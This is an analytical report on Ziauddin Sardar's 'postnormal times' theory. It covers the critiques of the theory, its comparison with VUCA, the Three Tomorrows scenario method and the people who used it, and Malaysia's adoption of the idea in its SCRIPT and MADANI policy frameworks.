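# The influence of Ziauddin Sardar's "postnormal times" on foresight

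## What postnormal times means, how critics answered it, and how it differs from VUCA

In *Welcome to postnormal times* (2010), the British-Pakistani writer Ziauddin Sardar called the present age "postnormal times". He described it as an in-between period in which "old orthodoxies are dying, new ones have yet to be born". The essay appeared in *Futures*, a leading foresight journal that Sardar had edited for more than a decade. Foresight, also called futures studies, is the organised study of several possible futures, rather than the prediction of one, to inform present decisions. Since 2010 the idea has become a theory with its own methods, a research centre and several books.

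Sardar first gave the essay as a lecture in London in October 2009, a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and many of its examples come from the recession, swine flu and climate change. In *Postnormal Times Revisited*, Sardar (2015) called it a summary of what he had learned from reading hundreds of papers submitted to the journal. The essay is indeed a synthesis, with many illustrations and no new data.

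### The claim

According to Sardar, a society in normal times can isolate a problem, hand it to the right discipline and expect a workable answer. He thinks this routine has broken down in economics, politics, public health and climate policy at the same time. He blames three forces, which he calls the three Cs: complexity, chaos and contradictions.

Complexity comes first because the other two grow out of it. Sardar's example is swine flu, a medical problem that he also traces to factory farming (a giant pig plant stands five miles from the Mexican town at the centre of the outbreak), to shoppers who want cheap meat, and to the air travel that carried the virus abroad. A health ministry controls very little of this. Sardar then draws on the philosopher Paul Cilliers to argue that any usable model of a complex system has to leave something out. Whatever is left out still interacts with the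 rest of the system, so nobody can work out in advance how much the simplification will matter. This is the most careful argument in the essay, and much of what Sardar says about control depends on it.

Chaos here has its technical sense, in which small causes can have very large effects. Networks produce these effects through positive feedback, where each reaction sets off more of the same. In September 2000, for example, a small group of British truckers protesting about petrol used mobile phones and e-mail to move quickly from one fuel depot to the next and nearly brought the country to a halt.

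Sardar singles out two contradictions. The first is that change is accelerating while much of social life stands still. Scientists needed 15 years to sequence HIV and 31 days to sequence the SARS virus, yet he thinks poverty in Africa is as bad as it was in colonial times. The second is that ignorance grows alongside knowledge. People do not know what they are ignorant of, the risks of new products such as nanomaterials will only show after years of use, and too much information hides what is important. Research cannot fill these gaps as easily as ordinary gaps in knowledge, because in some cases nobody has framed the question and in others the answer does not exist yet.

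Sardar argues that when accelerating change is added to the three Cs, uncertainty becomes central to decisions. His example is BSE, the cattle disease that arose in Britain in the 1980s. Scientific advisers had to weigh the cost of mass slaughter against a small chance that the disease would spread to people, and they had to act years before anyone could know whether it would cause a few deaths or a catastrophe. Cats caught it in 1990, but that did not settle whether people could. A human form was confirmed in 1996 and had killed 164 people in Britain by February 2009.

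Sardar therefore calls for abandoning the ideas of "control and management" and rethinking progress, modernisation and efficiency. He backs the point about efficiency with an argument, the Jevons paradox: when people use a resource more efficiently, they often use more of it in total, as drivers do when cars burn less fuel per mile. In place of control he recommends humility, modesty and accountability, a wider range of voices (including children and people of different cultures) and, above all, imagination. These are attitudes, and a civil servant who accepted all of them would still not know what to do differently at work. This gap is one reason later writers turned to methods.

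The word "postnormal" came from post-normal science, an approach that the mathematician Silvio Funtowicz and the philosopher Jerome Ravetz developed in the early 1990s for policy questions where facts are uncertain, values disputed, stakes high and decisions urgent. They wanted an "extended peer community", including the people a decision affects, to help judge the quality of scientific advice on such questions. Sardar adopted their word, their diagnosis and the idea of an extended peer community, and applied them to a whole age instead of one class of problems.

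### From one essay to a body of work

Responses came quickly. Gill Ringland (2010), in *Frameworks for coping with post-normal times*, agreed with the diagnosis and offered managers three tools, including scenarios and a four-level ranking of complexity. In March 2011 Merryl Wyn Davies, a frequent co-author of Sardar's, guest-edited a special issue of *Futures* on the subject. In her opening abstract, reproduced in NUSAP's *Special Issue on Post Normal Science* (2011), Davies refers to "controversy and debate" among futurists. Several of the objections discussed below come from the *Futures* issue.

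The idea's institutional home is the Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies (CPPFS). According to CPPFS's *History*, Sardar established the centre at East-West University in Chicago, and the centre became an international network in 2010. The same page describes Ravetz as Sardar's mentor, so the link with post-normal science is personal as well as intellectual.

Much of the later work came through this network. In 2021 a second journal, *World Futures Review*, ran a special issue, *Postnormal Matters* (Van Leemput, Hyökki and Jones, 2021), which mixes theory and workshop reports with a short story and a discussion of religion during the pandemic. The International Institute of Islamic Thought, a publisher and research body based in Virginia, has published several books with the centre, including *Emerging Epistemologies* (Sardar, 2022), which has an afterword by the Malaysian politician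 Anwar Ibrahim. There are also two anthologies, the first of which reprints the founding texts, including work by Funtowicz and Ravetz. The second, *The Postnormal Times Reader Volume 2* (2024), says that postnormal times "are already here", a firmer position than Sardar's 2015 answer of "Yes, and no" to the question of whether they had arrived.

Jordi Serra del Pino's chapter *From normal to postnormal futures* (2024) brought the theory into a general *Handbook of Futures Studies* from the academic publisher Edward Elgar. Liam Mayo's *An Introduction to Postnormal Times Theory* (2026) is the textbook. Its table of contents shows how much has been added to the original three terms. Change has four Ss (speed, scope, scale and simultaneity), ignorance can be plain, vincible or invincible, and uncertainty can be surface, shallow or deep. A section on methods covers the Three Tomorrows, a scenario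 scheme, and a set of animal labels for surprises.

At least five of the main authors and editors belong to the centre or its network. Sardar founded the centre. The project's website, Postnormal Times, lists Serra del Pino as its deputy director, and Van Leemput and colleagues describe themselves in their editorial as active in the network. Serra del Pino has also published *Postnormal Despite Himself* (2022), an appreciation of Sardar's life and work. Mayo, whose book the centre co-published, says he came to the theory through conversations with Sardar. These ties don't count against the ideas, but they make a long bibliography weak evidence of uptake, since much of it comes from one circle of colleagues developing a shared project. The critics of 2010 and 2011 therefore deserve more attention than their few pages might suggest.

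### The early objections

According to Sardar, Rakesh Kapoor objected that postnormal times is a Western idea and that the world looks very different from New Delhi. Much in the 2010 essay supports this objection. It describes the lost normal as a time of steady growth, trusted banks and politicians who mostly respected the rules, and Sardar illustrates the decline with the British health service, Eton and leaves on the railway line. A villager in India who never had reliable electricity or a clinic has not lost that normal.

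Sardar gave two answers that are in tension. He first denied the charge, saying that the theory is neither Western nor Eastern and that economic shocks and climate change affect India too. I think most readers would say this misses the point, because a country can be exposed to a shock without having had the same stability to lose.

 

Some paragraphs later, Sardar granted that modernity had never touched large parts of India, Africa and South America, and he concluded that postnormality arrives unevenly. On his account, a system can turn postnormal only if it has networks, complexity, positive feedback and contradictions. This is a much better answer, and it meets much of Kapoor's objection. But if only some systems in some places are postnormal, the word describes a condition of systems, and it is less clear why anyone should apply it to the times. Sardar also does not say how networked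 or contradictory a system must be to qualify.

His later work moves further towards Kapoor's position. In his article for Van Leemput and colleagues, he discusses the "last normal photo" that people posted during the first Covid lockdowns. The pictures showed concerts and restaurant dinners but left out refugees, the homeless and people with little to eat, for whom hardship was already normal. The website Postnormal Times now carries the same qualification, that what is postnormal in one place might be different in another.

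Sam Cole criticised the three Cs of complexity, chaos and contradictions. He suggested that people theorise in alliterating triads when they have no empirical connection between ideas, a habit he traced back to the Black Death. Sardar replied that researchers had spent decades gathering evidence on post-normal science, that evidence for the complexity of the world was overwhelming, and that alliteration helps people remember an argument. But Cole was asking whether the three Cs really combine to produce a distinct kind of period, and Sardar's reply does not answer that. Hardly anyone doubts that the world is complex.

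In the 2015 paper, Sardar tries to fill the gap with cases. Bitcoin fell from $213 to $63 in eight days in April 2013, jellyfish shut down a Swedish nuclear plant, and US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010. The 2010 crash is a good example because trading programs were reacting to one another, which is the mechanism the theory describes. But Sardar picked the cases because they fit. He seldom compares them with an earlier period, and he does not look for densely networked systems that remained stable.

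Some of the details are also wrong. The paper names Suthep Thaugsuban as the Thai prime minister whom protesters brought down in 2014, but Suthep led the protests. In the 2010 essay, Sardar says computing power doubles every year and so grows a billionfold in 25 years, but 25 doublings multiply it by about 34 million. These errors don't refute the theory, but they suggest that the examples are there more to give an impression of speed and disorder than to test anything.

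Cole also argued that humanity has come through strange times before and has enough knowledge in reserve to do so again. Sardar fairly replied, borrowing from Davies, that past success is no guarantee. He then went further, declaring the established disciplines unfit for the purpose and economics a major cause of the trouble. Yet his own case relies on those disciplines. He cites World Health Organization figures on antibiotic resistance, OECD growth forecasts and the economist Thomas Piketty on inequality, all as reliable sources.

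Jay Gary wanted to fit the essay into a longer history by adding the ecologist C. S. Holling's adaptive cycle, in which systems repeatedly grow, become rigid, break up and reorganise. According to Sardar, Gary placed the present world in the break-up stage, which Holling called omega. A cycle makes the current break look less exceptional, since societies will have passed through such stages before.

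Sardar rejected the omega label as too apocalyptic. He said "postnormal" is a fairly neutral word which implies that a new normal will follow and that people can shape it. But reorganisation also follows omega in Holling's cycle, so the two accounts are closer than he suggests. On the historical question, Sardar mainly asserts that people have never faced so many problems at once or such a pace of change. That claim needs more argument, given what Europe went through between 1914 and 1945.

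He did accept Gary's other point, that the theory needed more work and a robust framework. Eight years later, Serra del Pino wrote in *Postnormal Prometheus* (2023) that the theory had still offered only a broad explanation of change. It had "merely stated" that the three Cs act together, without thoroughly explaining how. This is a considerable concession from the centre's deputy director, and it supports Cole as much as Gary.

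The fourth objection came from Cubitt, Hassan and Volkmer (2010), who argued in *Postnormal network futures* that Sardar had overlooked the role of knowledge, which is moving out of individual heads and into technical networks. They saw these networks becoming major powers alongside the nation and the market. Sardar had written about networks at some length in 2010, but as channels through which panics and protests spread, whereas Cubitt and colleagues meant networks that hold knowledge and exercise power.

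Sardar did not contest this. He quoted their call to recognise "non-human agencies as political actors" and said that futurists should take it seriously. The 2015 paper also has long passages on trading algorithms, predictive policing and mass surveillance, which partly fill this gap. But most of the paper still treats technology as a source of chaos or as a tool of large corporations and governments. The suggestion that networks might be a third kind of power is mentioned favourably near the end but not developed.

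### VUCA, the better-known description

Many planners who have never heard of Sardar know the same unease as VUCA, which stands for volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous. strategy+business' *Leading in an Increasingly VUCA World* traces the acronym to the US military, which used it after the collapse of the Soviet Union to describe a multipolar world. It has since spread through business and government. Postnormal times has very different origins, in the philosophy of science and in criticism of Western modernity.

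Few sources directly compare postnormal times with VUCA. In an interview in Catalonia Today, *We have to prepare like never before*, a postnormal-times researcher cited VUCA and the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's "liquid times" as signs of a widespread feeling that events have gone beyond the normal, but did not take the comparison further. Mayo's list of rival names for the age, from "post-industrial" to "surveillance capitalism", does not include VUCA. The matching of terms below is therefore inferred from the two bodies of writing, not taken from a published comparison.

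| VUCA term | Nearest idea in Sardar | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility: fast, turbulent change | Chaos | Sardar adds a mechanism, positive feedback in networks |
| Uncertainty: outcomes are hard to foresee | Uncertainty and ignorance | Sardar treats uncertainty as a product of the three Cs, and thinks ordinary research cannot remove some kinds of ignorance |
| Complexity: many interlinked parts | Complexity | Almost the same idea; Sardar stresses that every model leaves something out |
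| Ambiguity: a situation open to several readings | Contradictions | Ambiguity concerns how people read a situation; contradictions are conflicts within society itself |

Postnormal times and VUCA overlap so much that workshop participants might not at first notice much difference if one vocabulary replaced the other. Two parts of Sardar's account have no counterpart in VUCA. The first is a theory of history, which places postnormal times between an old order and a new one, whereas VUCA describes conditions that could in principle fit any unsettled decade.

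The other difference is that Sardar distrusts the normal. A manager who uses VUCA can treat disorder as something that happens to a sound organisation, whereas Sardar sees the established order as the source of the disorder. His 2015 list of what "normal" includes runs from modernity and recognised academic disciplines to market fundamentalism, racism and polluting industries. This makes the idea political, but it also makes "normal" so broad that it is hard to say when it ended or what would count as its return.

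Postnormal times and VUCA differ most clearly in the advice that follows from them. *The VUCA approach as a solution concept to corporate foresight challenges* recommends agility for volatility, information and knowledge management for uncertainty, restructuring for complexity, and experimentation for ambiguity. Sardar would disagree with at least the second and third. More information can deepen ignorance when people already have too much, and he thought that each round of modernisation had left the British health service less effective.

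Sardar's own advice in 2015 starts from Ashby's law, a principle of cybernetics that only variety can cope with variety. He therefore recommends that planners bring in people who reason differently, look at connected problems together, and ask what ought to happen as well as what might. This could well catch things that a restructuring would miss. But it is harder to carry out, and nobody can easily check whether it worked, whereas a firm that restructures can at least find out whether it responds faster than before.

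VUCA has other proposed successors. The best known is BANI (brittle, anxious, non-linear, incomprehensible), which OnlinePMCourses (2026) says Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future introduced in 2020. Its "non-linear" comes close to Sardar's chaos, since Tech4Future's *BANI advancing beyond VUCA* explains it as effects far out of proportion to their causes, with the pandemic as the main example. A friend and colleague of Cascio's, writing at Serious Insights, rejects "incomprehensible" and thinks VUCA is adequate.

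Sardar's term is largely absent from this contest. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues) names four acronyms that have gained traction: VUCA, BANI, TUNA (turbulent, uncertain, novel, ambiguous) and RUPT (rapid, unpredictable, paradoxical, tangled). *The Language of Uncertainty* (Cebotari and Guțu, 2026), an article in a defence-management journal, lists the same four in its subtitle. The "paradoxical" in RUPT is closer to Sardar's contradictions than anything in VUCA, so even that part of his vocabulary now has an alternative.

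## The Three Tomorrows scenario method and who has used it

In his 2010 essay, Sardar asked planners for humility and imagination but gave them no procedure. He and John Sweeney, his colleague at the CPPFS, tried to supply one in *The Three Tomorrows of Postnormal Times* (2016), which appeared in *Futures* online in November 2015 and in print the following January. They called the Three Tomorrows "a new method" for practitioners as well as researchers. Using a scenario method takes more time and effort than agreeing with a theory of the age, so the method's users are better evidence of influence than a list of citations.

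### The complaint about Three Horizons

Scenarios are stories about how the future might turn out. Planners use them to test decisions, and usually keep the plausible ones. Sardar and Sweeney point out that the Latin *plausibilis* meant "worthy of applause", and argue that people tend to find a future plausible when they already find it acceptable. If so, planners who test scenarios for plausibility learn more about present attitudes than about the future.

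Their main target is Three Horizons, a popular method that began as a business tool and that Bill Sharpe and a colleague reworked in 2006. Its users draw a graph with time along the bottom and "strategic fit" (roughly, how well a way of doing things suits its circumstances) up the side. The first horizon is today's dominant way of doing things, which declines over time. The third exists now only as a weak signal but grows. The second lies between them, where new challenges unsettle the old order.

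Sardar and Sweeney object that this places the only real conflict in the middle future, although disruption is already under way. A planner might prepare for a future that has already passed, or assume that change arrives in a tidy sequence. They soften the complaint later in the paper, where they say planners can use the two methods together.

### The three tomorrows and their animals

The extended present covers roughly the next five to ten years, which existing trends have already largely shaped. In 2014 the departing editor of a gadget magazine boasted that he had predicted an Apple "iWatch" almost four years earlier. Sardar and Sweeney are unimpressed because wearable computers were already an established trend and he got the name wrong (a European firm had already registered "iWatch"). The extended present involves surface uncertainty, in which people know the direction of change but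 cannot estimate its size or the probability of its consequences. It also involves plain ignorance, which people can reduce by doing research or listening to others.

Familiar futures lie about ten to twenty years ahead. People know them from projections, advertising and science fiction. They include many alternatives and the general direction is unclear, which Sardar and Sweeney call shallow uncertainty. Ignorance about them is vincible, meaning that nobody can overcome it today but people may in time. The effects of genetically modified food on the food chain, for instance, will be clear only after at least a generation has lived with it.

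Unthought futures lie more than twenty years ahead. They fall outside the assumptions people reason with, though they are not unthinkable. Uncertainty is deep because people's whole way of understanding the system is inadequate, and ignorance is invincible because they cannot see what lies outside their worldview. The only remedy is to question that worldview, since more data will not help. Sardar and Sweeney took the terms "vincible" and "invincible" from Catholic ethics and changed their meanings.

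| Tomorrow | Rough span | Uncertainty | Ignorance | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended present | 5–10 years | Surface | Plain | Black elephant |
| Familiar futures | 10–20 years | Shallow | Vincible | Black swan |
| Unthought futures | Beyond 20 years | Deep | Invincible | Black jellyfish |

The animals make up the "postnormal menagerie", and two of the three came from other writers. Vinay Gupta described the black elephant in 2009 as an event that experts widely predict but everyone else ignores, then passes off as a black swan when it happens. Sardar and Sweeney's example is carbon dioxide, which scientists raised as a climate problem in a report to President Johnson in 1965. The black swan comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's 2007 book of that name. It is an outlier that even experts do not see coming, and it may be good or bad.

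Sardar and Sweeney's own addition is the black jellyfish, an ordinary thing that positive feedback drives out of control. The name refers to jellyfish blooms like the one at the Swedish nuclear plant. Warmer and more acidic seas encourage these blooms.

The table's columns are less consistent than they appear. Sardar and Sweeney define invincible ignorance with Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" and assign it to unthought futures. On the next page, they also call black swans unknown unknowns but place them in familiar futures. The black jellyfish is an odd symbol for the distant future, since the blooms have already happened. Postnormal Times' *Black Jellyfish*, on the project's own website, defines the term as covering events that can escalate "even instantaneously".

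Sardar and Sweeney's partial answer is that the tomorrows overlap and that something unthought can exist in the present. That is sensible, but it means the time spans add very little to the scheme. The kinds of ignorance are more useful because they help a planner decide whether to do more research, wait and watch, or question an assumption.

### Lag, creep and burst

Sardar and Sweeney also borrowed the term "manufactured normalcy field" from the writer Venkatesh Rao to explain why people fail to notice that a system is changing. Rao used it for the habits of mind that make new conditions feel ordinary. In his example of air travel, passengers sit in an aluminium tube moving at 500 miles an hour, but they feel little more than an ancestor could have felt on a fast chariot or a boat.

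Behind this screen a system can go through postnormal creep, in which it becomes more connected, complex and contradictory until feedback sets in. Postnormal lag is the refusal to see this happening, as when people deny climate change. Postnormal burst is when denial becomes impossible. In one of their examples, a public relations executive posted a joke about AIDS to her 170 Twitter followers before boarding a flight to Cape Town in December 2013. When she landed eleven hours later, she was the top trending subject worldwide, and she soon lost her job. Mayo has since added a stage called "tilt" between creep and burst.

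The advice on creep is the most practical part of the 2016 paper. While a system still functions, policymakers should cut unnecessary connections and deal with any black elephants. Once feedback has begun, they should try to block it and bring in more varied points of view. After chaos takes over, they can do little except keep trying to reduce the feedback and resolve the contradictions.

Sardar and Sweeney advise policymakers to look for postnormal creep by checking whether a system is complex, interconnected, contradictory and open to positive feedback. If it is all four, they think it will probably turn postnormal. But almost any large modern institution would meet these conditions, and they describe every national government as complex, interconnected and close to a tipping point. A government therefore can't use the test to decide where to look first.

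### Serra del Pino's correction

The 2016 paper gives a list of questions for each tomorrow. Some are very good, such as what issues people are too afraid or embarrassed to talk about, and what they think would never happen. But a reader who answered all of them would still have to turn the notes into scenarios.

In *Building Scenarios With the Three Tomorrows* (2021), Serra del Pino, the centre's deputy director, wrote that the Three Tomorrows are "not really a method" and that the 2016 paper does not explain how to develop them. He prefers to call them an approach, a structure that helps a researcher choose a suitable technique for each stage. He proposed a three-stage process, which the researcher repeats for each tomorrow: list the key items, ask triggering questions, and follow a few steps to build the scenarios.

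For the extended present, the key items are what the researcher knows about current change, what they don't know, and what they need to learn. The triggering questions are where change is heading, what impact it will have, and how large that impact will be. To build the scenarios, the researcher projects the trends, looks for combinations that could have a high impact, and writes the story that leads to each outcome. Trend analysis is the obvious technique. Where data are missing, Serra del Pino suggests interviews, focus groups or a Delphi study, which gathers experts' judgements over several rounds. A researcher who is confident about the two strongest trends can cross them in a two-by-two matrix to get four outcomes.

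He thinks students and researchers learn this stage quickly because it resembles ordinary research. He also thinks it is "deeply naïve" to rely on it beyond the short term, since it assumes change will continue in the same direction and at the same speed.

Exploring familiar futures takes awareness more than data. The key items are where novelty comes from, which other disciplines could help, and how to become more aware of one's own ignorance. The triggering questions are what new ideas to bring in and where to find them. The researcher then looks for emerging issues (early signs of change that are not yet trends), uses them to reassess the first set of trends, and writes scenarios that depart further from the present. Techniques include emerging issues analysis and the futures wheel, which traces the consequences of a change and then the consequences of those. Films and novels are also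 legitimate material. The researcher uses the two-by-two matrix again, but crosses the most uncertain factors instead of the most certain trends.

In unthought futures, the researcher critiques their own work. The key items are whether a bias is operating, whether the assumptions of a worldview limit what anyone can foresee, and what people need to unlearn. The triggering questions are whether the earlier scenarios still fit and which futures they left out. The steps are to identify what was unthought in those scenarios, restate it as a hypothesis about the future, and use the menagerie to check for bias. Serra del Pino recommends causal layered analysis, Sohail Inayatullah's technique for uncovering what underlies a position. He admits that such tools are better for criticising scenarios than for building them.

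This rearranges the 2016 scheme, in which Sardar and Sweeney gave each tomorrow its own animal. Serra del Pino brings all three animals into the last tomorrow and uses them to review everything written so far. His version is better, because planners can overlook an elephant in any of the three tomorrows. Most of the techniques are standard, and several serve more than one tomorrow. The approach adds an order in which to use them and a compulsory final round of self-criticism.

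He has tried the process for more than four years on students, scholars and professionals, at the centre, at Ramon Llull University in Barcelona and in his consultancy, and he says this experience proves that the approach works very well. It probably shows that people can follow the steps. But he reports no controlled comparison with another method, so his evidence doesn't show whether the same groups would have produced equally good scenarios with Three Horizons or a plain matrix.

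In *Postnormal Praxis Putting Postnormal Concepts to Work*, colleagues Mayo, Serra del Pino and Jones similarly reflect on years of running workshops with communities and organisations. *The Postnormal Times Reader Volume 2* goes further, describing the theory's methodology as "stress tested" and citing Covid-19 as an early opportunity to test it. But the relevant article interpreted a pandemic that had already begun, which is a much easier test than preparing someone for one.

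### An illustration: self-driving vehicles in a city

Serra del Pino mentions self-driving vehicles in cities as a change whose long-term effects nobody fully knows, but he does not develop the example. The following illustration, invented for this report, takes a city transport department through his process.

The department begins with the extended present. It knows how many driverless taxis are on its streets and what a ride costs, but not whether passengers are switching from their own cars or from the bus. A survey could settle that, so this is plain ignorance. Suppose fares are falling and most riders used to take the bus. Projecting both trends gives a scenario for the early 2030s in which the buses have lost their paying passengers to the taxis, and the city must subsidise bus routes or close them.

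For familiar futures, the department starts with the pictures everyone already has, from films with silent pods and advertisements in which the passenger reads while parks replace car parks. Then it invites a housing economist, who points out that people who can sleep or work in a car will accept a longer commute, so the city may spread. Using a futures wheel, the department works out that owners will send their cars home empty to avoid parking fees, the empty cars will fill the roads, and the city will start charging for them. This changes the first scenario, so that buses survive in the centre, where road charges make cars expensive, but disappear from the new suburbs.

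Next the department asks what both scenarios assumed, and notices that in both, people travel to things. Without drivers to pay, it might be cheaper for the clinic, the classroom and the shop to travel to people. A city built that way might hardly need a central business district, and its transport department's work would be closer to licensing market stalls.

Finally, it checks all the scenarios for the three animals. The elephant is congestion, because cheaper rides mean more rides, as in the Jevons paradox. The department's engineers have been warning about it while the mayor promotes the taxis. A candidate for the swan is a ban on human driving, which everyone in the room thinks impossible. The jellyfish is a routine software update that makes one company's cars stop where they are. The stopped cars block the crews sent to move them, stranded passengers order rides from rival companies,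 and the jam spreads. Sardar and Sweeney had already named cars among the networked systems that could turn postnormal, citing a magazine report about hackers disabling a Jeep on a highway.

Anyone who has run a scenario workshop would recognise the first two rounds. Asking about assumptions produced the least familiar idea, the travelling clinic, without any special technique. The software failure could happen next week, which is another reason to look for jellyfish in all three tomorrows, not only the last.

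### Who has used it

The centre itself has made the fullest use of the whole scheme. *Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times* (2019), by Sardar, Serra del Pino and Scott Jordan, a fellow of the centre, applies it to the future of Muslims worldwide. The centre published the book with the International Institute of Islamic Thought. The book begins with 19 chapters on trends, from population to Islamophobia. It then sorts emerging issues into elephants, swans and jellyfish, and ends with 25 short scenarios: ten for the extended present, ten for familiar futures and five for unthought futures. A set of framing questions introduces each group of scenarios.

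Two of the familiar futures begin with an attack that leaves Mecca uninhabitable. In one, Muslim sects blame each other and states crumble. In the other, Sunnis and Shias develop a shared theology, and pilgrims perform the hajj in virtual reality until they can rebuild the city.

The unthought futures follow the theory most closely, because the book first sets out three assumptions they are meant to escape. These are that Muslims must abandon Islam to progress, that correct religious practice would restore their lost power, and that Islam and Muslims will exist for ever, which the book calls a basic Muslim dogma. The first of the five scenarios drops the third assumption. After decades of war, nobody calls themselves a Muslim any more, and Islam survives only in history books. This is a bold scenario for a book from an Islamic institute, and it best demonstrates the purpose of the third tomorrow.

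Elsewhere the sorting is loose. One extended-present scenario has terrorists developing nanochips that attach themselves to the brain, which is hard to describe as the continuation of a trend. An unthought future in which Muslim fashion and banking become popular worldwide resembles a business forecast. In the abridged edition of *Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times*, Sardar and Jordan (2022) accept that readers may see the arrangement around the animals differently, and say that the aim is to think critically about the issues. That is reasonable, but it means the categories are prompts for discussion, and two people could sort the same scenario differently.

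Writers outside the centre have used less of the method. Keri Facer's *Imagination and the Future University* (2022) uses the animals and their matching kinds of ignorance but leaves out the three tomorrows. Facer, a professor at the University of Bristol, was then editor-in-chief of *Futures*, the journal Sardar once edited, so she comes from his field but not his centre. She argues that debate about universities consists mostly of complaints about the present and wishes for the future, with little about what might emerge in between.

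Facer fits the menagerie into Three Horizons, a method Sardar and Sweeney had criticised. She does so partly because the journal had organised its special section around that method. She places the animals in the second horizon, which she reads as mainly about what is emerging now. On that reading, the second horizon concerns the present at least as much as the mid-future, which makes Sardar and Sweeney's 2016 criticism much weaker.

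She also renamed the black swan and the black jellyfish, making the swan pink and the jellyfish rainbow-coloured. She argues that using blackness to stand for whatever is alien and threatening has racist consequences. She kept the elephant black because Gupta's joke depends on the colour.

Her elephants include climate catastrophe, ageing populations and falling fertility. Her swans are things that people in universities think will never happen, such as a free AI that could teach introductory courses as well as an overworked junior lecturer. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later, and free chatbots can now do much of what she described. This suggests that asking what people consider impossible can reveal things they should prepare for, but it doesn't count as a successful forecast, since the same list includes every prison becoming a centre of higher education.

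The jellyfish led to two scenarios. The "Campus of the Sky" is a university that drifts around the world, a result of Bristol's balloon and aircraft industries combining with pressure on land and carbon emissions. Facer built it mainly with a card game by Anna Tsing and Elizabeth Pollman. The "Pirate University" owes more to Sardar and Sweeney, because it starts from their question about which everyday thing might suddenly escalate. Facer's answer is the insecure employment of young academics. She compares them to sixteenth-century British sailors who became pirates because they could not find decent work in the peacetime navy, and suggests that today's postdocs may already be setting up rival institutions. The method made a real contribution here, although so far it has produced a research topic and no change at a university.

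The example from the insurance world borrows the least. In *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world* (2026), an article on the blog of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, the foresight consultant Roger Spitz presents a "Complex Five": the black jellyfish, the black elephant, the black swan, Michele Wucker's gray rhino (an obvious danger that people fail to act on) and the butterfly effect. Spitz credits the jellyfish to Sardar and Sweeney but attributes the elephant to the Institute for Collapsonomics rather than to Gupta by name. He leaves out the three tomorrows and the kinds of ignorance, and he bases his discussion of "deep uncertainty" on the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes.

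Spitz adapted the article from a paper he wrote with the head of foresight at the insurer AXA, so the jellyfish has reached the insurance industry. He gives no example, though, of an insurer that has changed a premium or a model because of it. He also changed the concept. His chart rates each animal for probability, impact, speed and evidence, and gives the jellyfish a low-to-medium probability and a high impact. Sardar and Sweeney had avoided the term "wild card" because they thought it belonged to risk management, and they argued that people can manage only their perceptions of risk. Spitz shares some of their doubts about prediction, and his advice to ask how a small disturbance might cascade is close to theirs.

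## Use by governments and international bodies

Malaysia has made the most use of postnormal times, helped by ties between Sardar and Anwar Ibrahim that predate the 2010 essay. Sardar was Anwar's education adviser in the 1990s, when Anwar was a senior minister. Anwar fell from power late that decade, later led the opposition, and became prime minister in November 2022.

### The book

Shortly before that election, Anwar launched *SCRIPT for a Better Malaysia* (2022). SCRIPT stands for sustainability, care and compassion, respect, innovation, prosperity and trust. Anwar and the CPPFS produced the framework together and share the book's copyright. Institut Darul Ehsan, in the state of Selangor, published the book in collaboration with the centre.

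Anwar makes Sardar's argument at length in the introduction. He describes a world of accelerating change and the three Cs, reprints the passage about dying orthodoxies, and concludes that conventional policymaking does not work in postnormal times. His evidence includes the local floods of the previous two years, which he blames on selfish actions by people who ignored the consequences for everyone else, rather than on God's will.

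He then sets out a procedure that most planners would find familiar. For each of the six values, policymakers compare the usual definition with a Malaysian one, state a vision and decide whom or what the policy is for. They then work out what it requires from eight angles, including law, education and rural life.

The second step adds what Anwar calls "the postnormal dimensions", in the form of questions:

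- **Complexity:** does the government have ways to cope with it, and could a simple measure change a complicated situation?
- **Contradictions:** where will resistance come from, whether the bureaucracy, interest groups or the street?
- **Chaos:** is everyone overlooking a potential chaotic event, and how would the government keep people informed during one?
- **Simultaneity:** how can ministries, companies and charities act at the same time when some of their goals conflict?

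A third step is to ask whether rapid change will soon make the policy redundant, and which scenarios might help. The last step covers monitoring and the institutions that would look after the policy.

Some of these are good questions. A government should work out who will protest before it cuts a fuel subsidy, for example. But a ministry can answer "yes" to "Are we prepared for a full-blown chaotic event?" and change nothing. Anwar also doesn't say who should ask the questions. He asks which new institutions should take ownership of a policy, then writes in the next sentence that he is generally against creating institutions because recent governments had become bloated.

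Shamim Miah, a senior fellow of the CPPFS, judges the framework more favourably, writing in a review on the project's website, Postnormal Times' *SCRIPT*, that it contains the infrastructure for dealing with the three Cs. Anwar had written only that policies must have the infrastructure to deal with chaos, a requirement still to be met.

Amrita Malhi, writing before the election in New Mandala's *Flipping the SCRIPT*, called the book a framework rather than a manifesto. She listed varied ideas from it, including student debt relief, a court for welfare matters and social credits for "positive actions", and thought it read like the result of a brainstorming session. Malaysians were to settle the details through a "polylogue", a discussion among many parties who keep their different ways of reasoning.

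### From SCRIPT to MADANI

On 19 January 2023, two months after taking office, Anwar launched MADANI as his government's policy framework. The name is a Malay acronym for the same six values, and as a word it suggests civility or civilisation.

The postnormal argument was still in the framework when it launched. That day the New Straits Times printed the framework in English, with all the questions and in wording almost identical to SCRIPT's. The Malay text, *Malaysia MADANI* (2023), also promises to steer the country through the "zaman pasca normal", or postnormal age, and includes the same questions about complexity, contradictions, chaos and simultaneity.

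The Malay text also presents the six values as drawn from God's commands in the Qur'an and as reflecting the Prophet Muhammad's character. SCRIPT quotes the Qur'an too, but Anwar describes the values there as shared Malaysian ones, and Miah says that religion is "intentionally absent" from them. The religious basis may well persuade more Muslim voters than a theory from a futures journal. It also makes the theory less necessary, because values from the Qur'an would apply equally in normal times.

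In *Budget 2023 Strategies* (2023), the Ministry of Finance explained MADANI in an information box that mentions the "complexity, contradictions, and chaos of post-normal times". It also reprinted SCRIPT's diagram and credited it to Institut Darul Ehsan and the CPPFS. This is strong evidence of the connection between MADANI and postnormal times because it comes from the government rather than from Sardar's colleagues.

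But the ministry left out the questions, apart from general advice to monitor policies and prepare for challenges. It used the six values as headings for its measures, some of which were older than the MADANI framework. The food security policy under "sustainability" began in 2021, and the RM1,500 minimum wage under "prosperity" took effect in May 2022, when Anwar was still in opposition.

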